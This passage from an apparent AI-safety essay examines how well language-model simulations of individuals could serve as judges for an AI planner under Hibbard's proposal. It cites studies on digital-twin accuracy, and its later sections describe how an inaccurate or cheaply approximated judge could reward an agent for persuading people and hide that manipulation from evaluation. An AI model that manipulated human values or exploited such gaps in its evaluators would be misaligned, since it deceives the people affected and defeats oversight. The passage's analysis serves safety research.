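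The last assumption requires a lot of data. If 20 yes-or-no facts are enough to describe a mind, there are about a million cognitive states. To observe each state 100 times, the designer needs about 100 million observations of people whom the AI isn't influencing. Learning how people respond to each of ten actions takes about a billion. A network can fill gaps in the data by treating similar states alike, but its forecasts for those gaps are accurate only to the extent that people in similar states respond alike.

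Faster computers don't supply missing data, and simulated people may not either. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) notes that adapting a language model to a survey still takes an unpredictable amount of data from real people. Predicting someone's opinion is also different from predicting how it would change. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) warns that a simulated person may give plausible answers without reacting to an intervention as a human would. The natural-shifts objective depends on those reactions.

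### How well language models simulate particular people

Language models are the closest anyone can currently build to Hibbard's model humans. Researchers already use them as judges. For example, *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) uses them to simulate adults with different skills, who then evaluate Canada's national AI strategy.

The most encouraging results come from *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, in which Park, Zou and colleagues simulated 1,052 real people using interviews about their lives. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers measured accuracy against how well participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Simulations based on interviews reached 83 percent of that benchmark, and adding survey answers raised this to 86 percent, according to the revised abstract of *Generative Agent Simulations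 of 1,000 People*, an earlier title for the same study. Simulations given only demographic facts reached 74 percent.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested simulated individuals on newer and more varied questions. They ran 19 studies with 164 outcomes and compared each person's answers with those of a "digital twin", a language model given that person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions. They scored accuracy by the distance between the two answers, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. They also measured correlation across people, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too.

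| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Random answers score 0.629, and most of the improvement over that score comes from the language model's general knowledge of people. The 500 answers add almost nothing to accuracy, though they help somewhat in telling people apart. Hibbard expects an advanced AI to know people as long-married couples know each other, and these twins fall far short of that. More data of the same kind may not close the gap. A summary one tenth as long worked about as well as the full set of answers, and Park and colleagues also found that the gains began to level off. Newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better, although stronger ones have appeared since.

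Hibbard's formula averages over many people, which makes errors about individuals matter less if they cancel out. In Peng and colleagues' studies, they often didn't. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which makes it about as accurate as a poll of ten real people. If human ratings of a future have a standard deviation of 0.25, the error is about 0.09. An agent could run 18,500 interviews to get within 0.01 of the twins' average, but that average would still be about 0.09 away from the human one.

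Predictions of population averages can be more accurate when researchers train a system to make them. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares simulated and real distributions of survey answers. On questions the system hadn't seen, about 4.5 percent of the simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.1 percent for a statistical model based on demographics. But those questions came from the same families of surveys as the training data, and an AI planning new futures would ask about situations no survey has covered.

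Evidence on how simulated people respond to change is mixed. *Position* (2025), which supports simulating people with language models, cites a study in which GPT-4 predicted 91 percent of the variation in average experimental effects, after adjusting for measurement error. Peng and colleagues found signs that models partly repeat published results. Their digital twins strongly tended to stick with the default option in a classic experiment, but not in a new one.

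The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (2026) similarly found that models with little information about people reduce real variety to a few simple types. Losing this variety weakens the protection for people who are badly off. Suppose half the population would rate a future at 0.2 and the other half at 0.8, but their simulations say 0.4 and 0.6. With the example function, the future should score 0.58, but the agent scores it at 0.62. The agent would then choose it over a future that everybody rates at 0.47, which scores 0.59.

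### How approximation can bring back manipulation

A fixed judge, even an inaccurate one, gives the agent no direct incentive to change people's values, provided that the agent can't alter the judge. But an inaccurate judge can create an indirect incentive. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than real people were, and thought targeted online advertising was less intrusive. Suppose people at the start would rate their current hiring method at 0.50 and AI hiring at 0.45, but their simulations rate AI hiring at 0.55. The agent gains by introducing AI hiring. If real people resist, it also gains by persuading them to accept it, unless the simulated judges notice the persuasion and lower their rating because of it.

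People asked to judge a possible future are less likely to notice the AI's manipulation if the designers save computation by showing them a less detailed version of that future. In a full simulation, a person with her original preferences might overhear a conversation and realise that the AI has been manipulating her friends. A one-page summary of the same future might include only the fact that most people support the new system.

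Another way to save computation is for the agent to question the model human who is already in the future, instead of running a second copy of the model to the start and arranging a visit. This shortcut would completely restore live evaluation. In the ten-day example, it would raise the rating for persuasion from 0.2 to 0.9. The problem would not show up in tests on cases where nobody's values change, because both methods would give much the same answers.

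Hibbard's sensible safeguard is to estimate the errors and keep the agent from acting until they fall below a set threshold. But the average error on recorded situations is a poor guide to the errors in the futures a planner will pick, because it picks them partly for their errors. As a better test, the designers could show people the plans the agent rates highest before launch and compare their ratings with the agent's. About 185 people, chosen at random, would be enough to reveal a large error in the average. They would still be judging the agent's own description of each future, so the test wouldn't catch manipulation that the description left out.
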